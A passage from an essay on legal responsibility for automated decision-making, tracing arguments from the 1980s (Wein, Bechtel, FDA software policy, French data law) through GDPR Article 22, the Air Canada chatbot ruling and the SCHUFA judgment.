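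Bechtel's condition excludes the expert systems of 1985, which did not adapt to their surroundings. The condition also seems too easy to meet, since Samuel's checkers program changed its play in response to its games, and nobody blamed it for losing. Besides adapting, responsible people can understand why a rule matters and choose to follow it. Bechtel could reply that these abilities are only more sophisticated forms of adaptation, but then his condition would depend heavily on how sophisticated the adaptation has to be.

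### The slave, the truck and the chatbot

Leon Wein, a law professor in Brooklyn, thought that some machines already had a kind of legal status. He compared them to slaves in early Roman law. If a slave injured someone, the owner had to hand the slave over to the victim. Under later law, the owner could pay compensation instead. The owner answered for the slave as he would for any other property. An employer today, by contrast, answers for an employee because the employee is acting on the employer's behalf. If an employee injures a pedestrian with the company truck, both he and the company are liable, but the truck is only a tool.

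Wein argued that unattended machines were becoming more like employees than trucks, and suggested treating them as "incomplete" legal persons, with duties but no rights. His evidence was that courts sometimes reached different results when a machine did a person's job. One of his main examples was the automatic defibrillator, which monitors heart patients and treats them without waiting for a doctor.

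The evidence does not really support the conclusion. Judges may well apply a different standard to a cash machine than to a bank clerk, but the bank still pays. Wein himself describes the case of a Mr Stagg, who deposited $608 in January and got a slip wrongly dated March. When he asked the bank to correct his account, people trusted the machine's record too much. The bank accused him of theft, and he spent two days in jail. He eventually recovered $50,000, of which the bank's president paid $19,000 and its vice-president $1,000.

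A Canadian tribunal considered a similar argument in 2024. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The case supports Moor's view and illustrates his fear that companies would use computers to avoid responsibility for their decisions.

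A court could not use Moor's principle to decide which person should pay, and under it the patient would get no compensation if everyone took reasonable care. Snapper's insurance and strict liability both deal with that without requiring a machine to be a person. The case for machine responsibility would be stronger if machines could own property, understand a duty and care about a penalty, but that would also be a reason to ask whether they had rights.

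### Rules that required a person

Lawmakers could also act before anything went wrong, by limiting what people handed over to machines. Thompson wanted a system to be licensed to act alone only if it could be shown to be fit to do so. The actual rules were less strict, and most depended on whether a person took part in the decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published a draft policy on software in September 1987. The agency planned not to actively regulate a program if "competent human intervention" would occur before the program could affect anyone's health. This would have exempted a program like MYCIN, because a doctor considered its advice, but not a computer that adjusted a patient's drug pump. The agency revised the draft in 1989, never made it final and withdrew it in 2005.

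Exempting software whose advice a competent person could check was a sensible way to concentrate on the most dangerous software, but it relied on the person checking, who was the weakest part of the arrangement. The word "competent" could have made the test demanding, because a tired doctor on the night shift may not be competent to check advice in someone else's specialty. A company seeking an exemption would naturally assume that she was. In 2016 Congress adopted a stricter version, under which advisory software escapes regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals examine the reasons for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The critiquing programs of the 1980s, which asked for the doctor's own plan first, would have been good candidates for this exemption.

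France's data protection law of January 1978 went further. When a decision involved judging a person's behaviour, a court could not base it even partly on an automated profile of that person's personality. A government office or a company could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for its decision. People also had the right to learn and challenge the information and reasoning behind any computer result used against them.

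The rule for courts was close to Weizenbaum's position because it applied no matter how accurate the profile was. The rule for offices and companies was a compromise. It left open how much a person had to contribute, so an official who glanced at a computer's result and signed the letter could say the decision was partly hers.

The European Commission addressed this danger when it revised its proposal for a European data protection law in October 1992. In its explanation, which named expert systems, the Commission warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a person may give it too much weight and abandon her own responsibility. An employer, for example, should not reject someone solely because of a computerised personality test. The Commission worried more that people would stop making decisions than that machines would take them over.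 Bainbridge and Woods had also feared that people would stop making decisions.

The rule became Article 15 of a European directive in 1995 and, in a revised form, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Pagallo (2017), in *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, connected these provisions with a right to an explanation, because an organisation must tell people when it makes automated decisions about them.

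Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would probably cover a program that set the gentamicin dose by itself, but not one whose advice a doctor had really considered. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after seeing her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, so having a person sign off at the end was no longer enough to keep a decision outside Article 22.

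In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The European Parliament and the member states were still considering the change at the start of 2026. Britain, which had kept the rule after leaving the European Union, had already passed a law in 2025 that allows most automated decisions as long as people can object and obtain a human review. The law keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive information, such as a patient's health.
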